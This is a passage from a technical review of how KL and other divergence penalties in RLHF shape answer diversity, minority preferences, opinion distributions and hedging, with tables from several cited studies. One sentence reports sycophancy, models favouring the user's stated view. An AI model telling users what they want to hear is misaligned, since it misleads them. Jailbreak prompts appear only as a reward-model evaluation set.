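| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Raising α increased accuracy on the first attempt but reduced coverage over many attempts. Of the 200 test problems, the α = 0.25 model solved 177 within 256 attempts, the starting model 173 and GRPO without a penalty 162. GRPO must therefore have lost at least 11 problems that the starting model could solve. The α = 0.25 model lost only three, but GRPO made more of the moderately difficult problems easy.

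The proofs also became less varied. A tactic is a command that breaks a proof goal into simpler ones. The entropy of the models' tactic choices was 2.81 before training, 2.65 after training at α = 0.25 and 1.57 after training at α = 0.999. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times.

The α-DPG experiment is the best controlled, because every run used the same target, starting model, problems, learning rate and number of samples. The differences therefore come from α and from the cap, which matters mainly when α is low. Coverage differed by 13 problems between the lowest and highest α, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Differences between neighbouring settings are less reliable, since pass@256 rose from 84.5% at α = 0.95 to 86.0% at 0.96, then fell to 81.5% at 0.97.

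But the high-α end of the range is a poor stand-in for RLHF. The filtered target gives wrong answers zero probability, so the reverse KL to it is infinite for any policy that makes mistakes, and α must stay below 1. In practice, the run at α = 0.999 shows the effect of optimizing the reward alone. GRPO with β = 0.1 is a better stand-in because it corresponds in principle to a reverse-KL fit to a slightly softer target. It solved 174 problems within 256 attempts, three fewer than α-DPG at α = 0.25, and its entropy over tactics was 2.67. Adding a strong penalty recovered 12 of the 15 problems that separated GRPO from the best α-DPG model.

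Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of reverse KL, because the run may have used GRPO's usual K3 penalty, which acts as a forward KL.

Changing the reward also worked fairly well. A version of GRPO that favours correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability reached 67.7% on the first attempt and 86.0% within 256 attempts, about the same as α-DPG at α = 0.9. None of the models came close to the target on the test problems. The target is always right on any problem that the base model can solve, whereas the α = 0.25 model was right on 62% of its attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one model.

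### Keeping old answers while learning new ones

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the divergence penalty in *The Choice of Divergence*. Their framework, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training prompt from the starting model and separates the prompts that the model almost always gets right from the rest. It then trains on the harder prompts with the reward alone, and on the easy ones with only a divergence that keeps the policy close to correct answers saved from the starting model.

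In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using the BIRD dataset. They then tested the models on BIRD, a second SQL dataset called Spider, and six sets of mathematics problems. Greedy accuracy in the table is the accuracy when the model always picks the most likely token. Li and colleagues number the alpha family in the opposite direction, so their 0.2 appears here as 0.8.

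| Training | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.8, saved answers | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5, saved answers | 60.8 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| α = 0.2, saved answers | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
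| Forward KL, saved answers | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon, saved answers | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The "no penalty" row shows DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The penalised runs used the same settings. On BIRD, forward and reverse KL did equally well, and every trained model in the table solved fewer problems within sixteen attempts than the untrained model. Forward KL did better on tasks outside the training data. The forward-KL model kept its mathematical ability, while the reverse-KL model lost about 12 points.

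Li and colleagues blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL for such losses, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The reverse-KL run had no saved answers. It applied its penalty to the policy's own samples on all the prompts, and kept training on the reward for the easy ones. The runs therefore differed in the direction of the divergence, the source of the samples, the prompts that the penalty covered and the prompts that earned a reward.

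The gain could come from training on saved answers rather than from the mass-covering divergence. On the easy prompts, the forward-KL version amounts to rejection sampling fine-tuning. Li and colleagues describe it as a form of experience replay, a standard remedy for forgetting in which a model keeps practising old examples while it learns new ones. In the main experiments, the method also saved only one answer per prompt, so the saved set contained no alternative answers to the same question. Such a set seems more likely to preserve old skills than alternative answers.

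The run at α = 0.8 helps to separate the explanations, since its divergence is close to reverse KL but it has the saved answers. On mathematics it scored 57.9, more than nine points above the reverse-KL run, and forward KL added only three more. Most of the benefit on mathematics therefore seems to come from the saved answers and the split between easy and hard prompts. On Spider, however, the α = 0.8 run did no better than reverse KL, and scores rose steadily as α fell.

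That steady rise is the best evidence in the paper for an effect of the divergence itself, but the strength of the penalty also varied between runs. All the alpha runs and the forward-KL run used a penalty weight of 0.01, which gives a different push under each divergence. Suppose the policy has let a saved answer fall to a hundredth of its original probability. Differentiating the paper's formulas with respect to the log-probability of that answer gives an upward push of 1 for forward KL, 0.49 for α = 0.2, 0.18 for α = 0.5 and 0.08 for α = 0.8. The runs with lower α may have kept more simply because their penalty pushed harder.

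Changing only the penalty's weight has about as large an effect as changing the divergence. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence held fixed, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 improved pass@16 from 68.1 to 72.4 on BIRD and from 80.8 to 84.1 on Spider. Using more saved answers, by applying the same penalty to all the training prompts, raised pass@16 to 76.6 on BIRD and 90.3 on Spider. However, greedy accuracy on BIRD fell to 57.4, lower than with no penalty.

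In a smaller test that measured variety directly, Li and colleagues built a model that answered SQL questions in five styles, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, whereas with forward KL the model kept more of the styles. The standard explanation predicts the collapse under reverse KL, but training on saved answers could also have helped the forward-KL model keep the styles.

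The gains appeared in more than one model. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, average pass@k rose from 65.4 to 70.4 with forward KL and 68.0 with reverse KL. Llama trained on mathematics scored 54.4 with forward KL and 49.6 with reverse KL, both below its starting 55.1. A 32-billion-parameter SQL model reached a pass@16 of 80.8 on BIRD with forward KL, compared with 78.8 with GRPO and 79.8 before training. These results make DPH-RL a credible method for preserving existing abilities, whichever of its components is responsible.

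### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* aims for the benefits of forward KL without needing samples from the target. Its method, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO, computed over the group of answers sampled for one prompt. The target gives each answer in the group a share proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is a temperature. The policy's share for each answer is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. The term is the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares.

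DMPO's target leaves out the reference model, so answers with equal rewards get equal shares even if the reference model strongly prefers one. DMPO therefore changes the target as well as the way of fitting it, much as MARA does. It also replaces forward KL with squared error to keep the gradients from growing too large. Every sample comes from the current policy, so an answer the policy has stopped producing never enters the comparison.

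Averaging over tokens makes the term much weaker than it looks. Suppose two 400-token answers have equal rewards and average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3 per token. The policy is e⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁷) times as likely to write the first, so in practice the second has vanished. Yet in a group of two, their shares under the averaged term are 52.5% and 47.5%. This is close to the target's even split, so the squared error is only about 0.0006 and the term barely penalizes the loss of the second answer.

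DMPO performed better than GRPO. The tests used ten optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, and scored each valid solution against one from a standard heuristic. Invalid solutions scored zero. DMPO averaged 43.9% on problems given as text, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems given as images, compared with 38.4%. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

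These scores measure the quality of solutions, not their variety, so a model could improve on them while becoming more repetitive. DMPO's entropy was in fact lower than GRPO's during training, which the paper interprets as structured diversity. An ablation also counts against the idea that DMPO's gain comes from covering more of the target. If it did, the version with the Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of squared error should have shared in the gain, but it scored 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO's 38.4%. The ablation lists 43.9% for squared error, but that appears to be the text result, while GRPO's figure comes from the image version. The matching image result for squared error is 43.1%, still clearly higher than GRPO's.

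### A result in favour of reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics. Their paper is mainly about how to assign the KL penalty to individual tokens. An early token affects all the text after it, and therefore how far that text diverges from the reference model. GRPO's usual penalty doesn't account for this effect. To include it, they sum log(π/π_ref) over each token and all later ones, multiply the sum by β, and subtract the result from that token's advantage.

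To compare the directions, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with forward and reverse versions of this penalty, using K3 estimates. K3 is never negative, so its sum over later tokens can only penalize a response. In two more runs, they subtracted a rough average to offset this. The table gives pass@16 in percent.

| Benchmark | Forward | Reverse | Forward, average subtracted | Reverse, average subtracted |
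|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 19.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 47.8 |

Without subtracting the average, reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on five of the six benchmarks. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the model's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. With the subtraction, the results were mixed. On MATH500, it lowered reverse KL's score by 17 points, nearly twice the gap between the two directions without it, and left the score slightly below the untrained model's 69.7%. These results are weak evidence for either direction because they depend so much on a secondary choice and come from one small model.

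It is also unclear how well the forward version represented forward KL, because the paper gives two formulas for the forward K3 estimate. The main-text formula averages to forward KL when the samples come from the policy, as they did in training, but the appendix formula does so only when they come from the reference model. With samples from the policy, the appendix formula would instead have steeply penalized outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. That would discourage the policy from spreading out, which a mass-covering penalty should encourage.

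A method could also score best at pass@16 by raising accuracy quickly, without preserving rare solutions, because this small model was still improving on most benchmarks at sixteen attempts. In the Lean experiment, the base model overtook GRPO only at around sixteen attempts, and the advantage of low α was clearest at 256.

Yao and colleagues' larger experiments show that a reverse-KL penalty can raise pass@k when it is assigned to the right tokens. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method reached a pass@16 of 63.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 53.1% for no penalty and 51.3% for GRPO's usual penalty in the loss. It also led on the other five benchmarks. But with a 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better on four of the six.

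The conflict with Li and colleagues may be smaller than it seems, because "forward KL" meant different training in the two papers. Li and colleagues trained their model on correct answers saved from the starting model, whereas Yao and colleagues' model saw only its own samples and so could not relearn a solution it had stopped producing. The source of the samples does not fully explain the difference, since α-DPG also learns from the policy's own samples and still covered more problems at low α. But α-DPG fits an explicit target, whereas Yao and colleagues changed only a penalty. An experiment could separate these effects by crossing the two directions of KL with the two sources of samples and weighting the penalties to be equally strong, but none of these papers ran one.

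## Why minority preferences shrink

Suppose a question of taste divides a population 60 to 40. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model "distributionally pluralistic" if it gives each answer as often as that population does, here 60% and 40% of the time. A "steerably pluralistic" model faithfully takes on a given perspective when someone asks for it. A model can have either property without the other. One that always gives the majority answer by default, but puts the minority's case well on request, is only steerably pluralistic. One that splits its answers 60–40 whichever group it is supposed to speak for is only distributionally pluralistic. (Their third kind of pluralism is a single answer that presents several views.)

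The lopsided tuning in Dierking and colleagues' experiment damaged steerability. Most of the theory about minority preferences concerns the distributional kind.

### How a 60–40 split becomes near-unanimity

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF does to a divided population when the reward model is perfect. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model sets the reward gap so that e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The RLHF target then multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5^(1/β). Suppose the reference model favours A by 80 to 20, or odds of 4 to 1. The last column uses the formula given earlier for a forward-KL penalty.

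| β | Target odds, A to B | Share of A, standard RLHF | Share of A, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 231 to 1 | 99.6% | 96% |

The reference model's preference distorts the split at every β, towards either the majority or the minority view, and a β below 1 also exaggerates the majority's lead. If the reference model favoured B by 80 to 20 instead, the target would give A, the majority view, only 27% at β = 1 but about 94% at β = 0.1.

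Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" only for the extreme case in which the reference model already gives one answer almost all of the probability, so the target gives the other almost none. They report that, for random pairs of responses to the same prompt, their reference models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much less extreme. They suspect that response length is the cause, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

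The finding is weaker evidence about opinions because two long answers can both favour A and still differ a thousandfold in probability due to their wording. The share of answers favouring A is the total probability of all such answers, however they are worded, so we can infer little about it from the probability ratio of two particular texts.

The KL penalty softens the collapse, although the paper attributes the bias to it. Without the penalty, the model would always give the answer preferred by the majority, even a majority of 51%. The shares in the table are those of the target distribution itself, so they don't result from mode-seeking.

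### Other penalties keep the bias

Changing the f-divergence penalty cannot remove the bias, as an even split shows. If people are divided 50–50 between answers A and B, the two answers have equal rewards. The optimality condition given earlier, r = βf′(π/π_ref) + constant, then requires π/π_ref to be the same for both. If the reference model favours A by 80 to 20, the optimal policy therefore does too, whichever strictly convex f the developer chose.

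Xiao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a formula that multiplies the reference probability by a function of the reward. The formula omits a constant needed to make the probabilities sum to one. This constant cancels for the usual KL penalty but not for other penalties, so the formula gives wrong values for those, although the conclusion still holds.

They add that other divergences distort preferences even when β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. The forward-KL penalty then turns a 60–40 split into 59.8–40.2, but it turns a 90–10 split into about 82–18, which overstates the minority's share. At small β, changing the penalty raises B's share in the table from 0.4% to 4%, still well below the 40% that people gave it.

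### Replacing the penalty with entropy

Xiao and colleagues then look for a regulariser R, a function of a response's own probability, that makes the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences. They want Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))] to reach its maximum at π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)).

1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability between responses cannot help, so r(y) + R(π) + πR′(π) is the same constant for every response.
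2. Under the desired policy, r(y) = log π(y) + constant. Substituting gives R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.
3. The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.
4. On average, C₁ is a constant and C₂/π comes to C₂ times the number of possible responses. Neither affects the optimum, which leaves −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy.

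The new objective is the expected reward plus the entropy, which has a weight of one. In the example, it gives A a probability of 60%. Up to a constant, the objective equals the negative reverse KL from the policy to the desired distribution, so the proposed fix for shrinking minority preferences keeps reverse KL and changes the target.

The reference model had also kept the policy's text readable, so removing it from the target made nonsense more likely. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings, nearly all of them nonsense. Suppose every readable string scores 10 points more than every nonsensical one. Each readable string is then 22,000 times as likely as each nonsensical string, but if nonsense outnumbers readable text by a billion to one, the policy will still generate nonsense almost every time. The reward model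 may not score nonsense poorly either, because it was trained on ordinary text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, which is high for unnatural text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344 with the entropy objective and about 7 with standard RLHF. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B (7.2 versus 5.5).

Their practical version applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a cutoff, and applies the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. They prove that the policy then matches the reward model's preferences among the responses above the cutoff. But the best cutoffs in the experiments were mostly 0.3 and 0.5, and a complete response of a hundred tokens almost never has a probability that high. The software presumably applied the cutoff to single tokens, which the proof does not cover.

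To measure the mismatch, they took two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence from the policy's relative probabilities for the pair to the reward model's preference. The table gives the comparisons behind their main reported improvements of about 29% and 41%.

| Model and method | Mismatch | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
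| Llama-2-7B, cutoff 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, cutoff 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The remaining mismatch is large. A policy that was always certain of its preferred response would score 1.57 if the reward model gave that response a probability of only 21%. Entropy fell in both models, although the method is meant to reward it, and responses more than doubled in length. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the policy on responses above the cutoff. The experiment shows that the models agreed more closely with a reward model about pairs of texts, but not that they expressed a wider range of opinions.

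### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model but stop one number from controlling two things. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the penalty's entropy term a weight of its own, written γ here, and leaves β to control closeness to the reference model:

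E_π[r(y)] + γ × (entropy of π) + β E_π[log π_ref(y)].

For two answers, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/γ) × s^(1/γ), where s is the share of people who prefer the answer. Setting γ = β gives ordinary RLHF. With both at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability, the policy gives the answer preferred by 80% of people 99.9999% of the time. In the 60–40 example with β = 0.1, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers A's share from 99.6% to 94%. Raising γ to 1 lowers it to 63%, not quite to 60%, because the reference model still has some influence. Setting β to 0 as well would give Xiao and colleagues' original objective, which produced unreadable text.

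Raising γ has the same effect on the optimum as raising the temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, so the chance of a nonsensical token grows with the length of the answer. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a DPO version of their objective and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs, and on six of them it beat every sampling method they tried.

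They also collected 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and a judge model rated how much each response agreed with the statement. With γ set to twice β, the ratings varied more than under DPO. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 reached a similar spread but produced broken text. They measured only the spread, so we don't know whether the mix of views came closer to that of any population.

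On hard school mathematics problems, a γ only 1.1 times β raised the success rate within 128 attempts from 48.8% to 58.3%. On medium ones it lowered the rate from 85.3% to 81.1%. Performance was best with γ well below 1, the value that gives near-proportional answers. Slocum and colleagues think noisy data may be one reason. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in one of their training sets, and much of that disagreement may be random error, which favouring the majority would help cancel out.

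### Should answers follow the shares of preferences?

Pairwise preferences need not determine how often a model should give each answer, though proportional methods treat them as if they do. Suppose 40% of people rank three policies left, middle, right, another 40% rank them right, middle, left, and 20% put the middle first and split evenly on the other two. The middle policy beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and left and right tie. Bradley-Terry scores fit these results exactly, and a language model that answers in proportion to the scores chooses the middle policy 43% of the time, although only 20% of people put it first. Xiao and colleagues assume a model of rankings in which these two percentages would be equal, but real opinions can easily violate that assumption.

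Neither figure is obviously right. The middle policy is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every rival in a head-to-head vote, so a model that always recommended it would please a majority in each comparison. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats the choice between proportional answers and the Condorcet winner as a trade-off. Its method works out which population shares are consistent with the pairwise data, and a setting moves the policy between the two.

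As with MARA, an answer with more acceptable phrasings also gets more probability. If A has ten phrasings and B has one, matching the scores gives A 94% of the answers instead of 60%. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that adding a near-copy of a response can also substantially change the rewards learned by standard methods. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates this sensitivity to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by how many others they beat on each ballot. It also describes a weighted loss that is robust to near-copies if preferences vary smoothly between similar responses.

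Even when a model gives each opinion in the right proportion, sampling from it is only sometimes useful. Someone who asks once receives one view and cannot see the distribution behind it. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a proportional model would voice harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match. They recommend proportional models for tasks such as simulating a survey, but not for customer support. Xiao and colleagues likewise want models to match these proportions only where no single answer is correct. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for researchers to state whose judgements they are matching, such as those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup.

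### Opinion distributions in tuned models

Surveys are a natural test of distributional pluralism. In an early comparison of several model families, Sorensen and colleagues found that almost every tuned model was further from human answers than its base model. For US answers to a set of global opinion questions, the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) was 0.36 for the base Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the tuned version.

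In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of getting an opinion distribution from a model. They asked for many interview-style answers to 59 Pew Research Center questions about the economy and had a judge model sort the answers into the survey's options. They also asked each model to state the percentages directly. The table gives the total variation distance from the human distribution.

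| Model | Sampled answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The tuned models could describe the population's views better than the base models could, but their own answers reflected those views much less well, even at a temperature of 1.5. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes a similar gap on multiple-choice surveys, where answer probabilities concentrate on one or two options while the distributions that models state are closer in shape to human opinion. So narrower answers don't mean that a model has lost information about minority views.

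The base models are a modest benchmark, since giving every option the same probability scores 0.27. They also shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their real size. The tuned models roughly doubled the differences, which suggests that they caricature the groups. Steering a tuned model towards a group can therefore change its answers greatly without representing the group well.

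Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in twelve countries and asked for each person's answer. The standard deviation of the Llama 3.1 70B base model's answers was 1.22 times that of the human answers. This ratio fell to 0.59 after SFT, and was 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 after RLVR. The 1/β exponent implies that preference tuning will magnify majorities, but in this pipeline the spread halved during SFT, before preference tuning.

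Not all of that fall is lost human diversity. The base model's predictions were also less accurate on average, so some of its extra spread was probably error. Ziaei's main tests also took the model's most likely answer for each person, which reduces the spread even for a perfectly calibrated model. Predicting a person's answers from a few facts pulls them towards the average, whatever the method. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that random forests, a statistical method with no alignment training, also gave too little variance when predicting survey answers, with a variance ratio of 0.72 against 0.67 to 0.85 for language models.

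The loss also varied by country. After further DPO on the survey's own data, the Tulu 3 model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread in Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. Sampling at a temperature of 1 raised its overall ratio of model to human spread only from 0.50 to 0.51, so always choosing the most likely answer did not cause this model's loss.

### Training on distributions

Developers can also train for distributional fit directly. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including survey responses, individual preferences and random draws. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many outputs from the same source, in random order. The model trains with the usual SFT loss, applied only to the outputs. It has only the description when predicting the first output, so it minimizes its expected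 loss by matching the source's distribution. When predicting later outputs, it learns to adjust to the examples it has seen.

The models were tested on data sources left out of training. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answers and human answers to the global opinion questions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
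| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning fitted the target distribution better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The gains are small, but these scores cover only valid answers. Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for base models. Ordinary instruction tuning also hurt steerability, which is how well a model adapts to examples of a particular person's or source's answers. It significantly lowered accuracy on such tasks in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven.

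An ablation separates the effect of the data from that of the loss by minimising forward KL in every run. Applying the same procedure to ordinary capability tasks, which mostly have one right answer, gave an average divergence of 0.111, worse than the base models' 0.083. An equally small sample of the varied data gave 0.086, and the full set gave 0.069. In each case, forward KL covered only what the data contained. Starting from instruction-tuned weights also gave 0.069, so the earlier narrowing was reversible.

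*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar recovery from SFT on three large opinion surveys. Three of its four models began with answers that were too concentrated, but their diversity approached the population's after training on enough human responses. Ziaei, by contrast, found that SFT on the World Values Survey slightly reduced the spread of Qwen 3.5 9B's answers, from 0.73 to 0.68 of the human level. That test again counted only the most likely answer for each person, so it would miss any minority answer that the model had learned to give a realistic probability but did not rank first.

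## Why aligned models hedge

Minority answers can also disappear into a compromise. A model asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre may set out the case for each side and decline to choose. People call this hedging, but they use the same word for three behaviours with different causes:

- Spread: the model gives different answers when asked repeatedly, and each answer commits to one position.
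- Balance: a single answer presents several positions without fully committing to one.
- Doubt: the answer includes words such as "I think" or "I'm not sure".

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) distinguish balance from doubt in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*. They take their definition of hedging from international relations, where it means arguing both sides to stay neutral. Divergence theory applies directly only to how widely a model spreads probability across responses, because a divergence depends on the probability of each response, not its content.

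### Mixed answers and balanced answers

Suppose the target distribution contains two equally likely responses, "Yes, it saves lives" and "No, it costs too much". A model that can represent this distribution will match it under either direction of KL, and each of its answers will take a side. Now suppose the model must choose the reason independently of its first word. The best fit under forward KL then splits evenly between yes and no and between the two reasons, so half of its responses are mixtures such as "Yes, it costs too much". Reverse KL is infinite for that fit and lowest, at log 2 (about 0.69), when the model always gives the same one of the two target responses.

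Mixtures of "yes" and "no" answers are the textual counterpart of the Gaussian that fills the gap between two peaks, but they are incoherent rather than balanced. For a KL divergence, "There are good arguments on both sides" is a separate response with its own probability under the target, not a midpoint between yes and no. If that probability is tiny, neither direction of the divergence encourages the model to produce the response often. A large transformer can also easily track whether it began with "yes", so it can avoid mixing the two answers. Fluent, balanced answers are therefore poor evidence of a mass-covering fit.

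A mode-seeking fit should concentrate on one peak of its target distribution. Balanced answers from preference-tuned models seem inconsistent with this, unless the balanced answer is itself the highest peak.

### How a compromise wins

If two equally large groups of raters each give their own side's answer a reward of 1, the other side's answer 0 and a balanced answer 0.6, the average reward is 0.5 for each one-sided answer and 0.6 for the balanced one. The table shows the balanced answer's probability under the RLHF target distribution for two reference models. One assigns all three answers equal probability, and the other assigns 2% to the balanced answer and 49% to each one-sided answer.

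| β | Balanced share, equal start | Balanced share, 2% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 5.3% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

At a small β, a small difference in reward can make a model give the same answer almost every time, as in preference collapse, but here it is a balanced answer that neither group likes best. The target distribution itself is this concentrated, so the direction of the divergence is not the cause.

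If one group makes up more than 60% of the raters, its answer has the highest average rating. The balanced answer also loses if both groups rate it below 0.5. In this example, a model would therefore give a balanced answer when raters are evenly divided and take a side when most of them agree.

It also predicts that answers should become less balanced when the prompt reveals the user's opinion, if raters reward agreement with it. An answer that takes the user's side then scores 1, which is 0.4 more than the balanced answer. At β = 0.05, this gap multiplies its odds relative to the balanced answer by about 3,000. Consistent with this, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the crowd's views when given the user's beliefs, and attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

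### Choices between pairs

The example averages ratings, whereas RLHF usually learns from choices between two responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when its input omits "hidden context", meaning information that affects those choices, such as the rater's group. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, which here is a response's average chance of being chosen over each other candidate.

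Borda count ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, not by how strongly people prefer them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. Mentioning the grant has the higher average value because it matters so much to the minority, but answers that mention it lose most comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from people's choices alone.

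This weakens the two-group example. If raters always choose the response they rate higher, the balanced answer beats each one-sided answer in one group and loses to it in the other. All three answers tie, so the target keeps the reference model's proportions.

The balanced answer can regain its advantage when raters' choices are noisy. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with the ratings above, the balanced answer wins 52.3% of its comparisons. The learned reward gap is 0.094, which raises the balanced answer's probability to 77% at β = 0.05 if all the answers start out equally likely. Multiplying every rating by ten makes the raters more decisive, which reduces the gap to 0.031 and the probability to 48%.

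Moderate raters have a similar effect even without noise. In the earlier example of three policies, 20% of people put the middle one first, and it beat each rival by 60 to 40. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the target distribution gives that policy 97% of the probability.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context on a dataset in which some comparisons favor the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They evaluated reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Merging the labels produced rewards that reflect neither standard consistently. The experiment did not involve contested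 opinions or balanced answers, so it supports the account of aggregation directly but the account of hedging only indirectly.

Their remedy estimates a range of scores for each response and uses the lowest as its score. One version lowered the figure from 25.1% to 13.4%, with a small loss in accuracy on helpfulness. On a divided question, however, this rule would favour hedging more strongly. The lowest score is 0 for either one-sided answer and 0.6 for the balanced one, so the balanced answer's lead would grow from 0.1 to 0.6.

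### Do raters prefer the balanced answer?

Only one study here comes close to testing the ratings that the example assumes. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on value-laden topics. Each prompt had one response meant to agree, one meant to disagree and one meant to balance the two, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not.

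The response meant to be balanced was the single winner on only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted it on 73. Ties were probably common with three raters, and the analysis may have lowered the count of 14 by how it broke them. The totals are more informative. Participants accepted the balanced response in 60% of judgements and the other two in 66% and 69%. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses.

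These results are evidence against the example as a general explanation of hedging. In the example, the balanced answer wins because each group rejects the other side's answer outright, but these raters often accepted both sides' answers. However, the test was small, and some responses did not take the stance the researchers intended.

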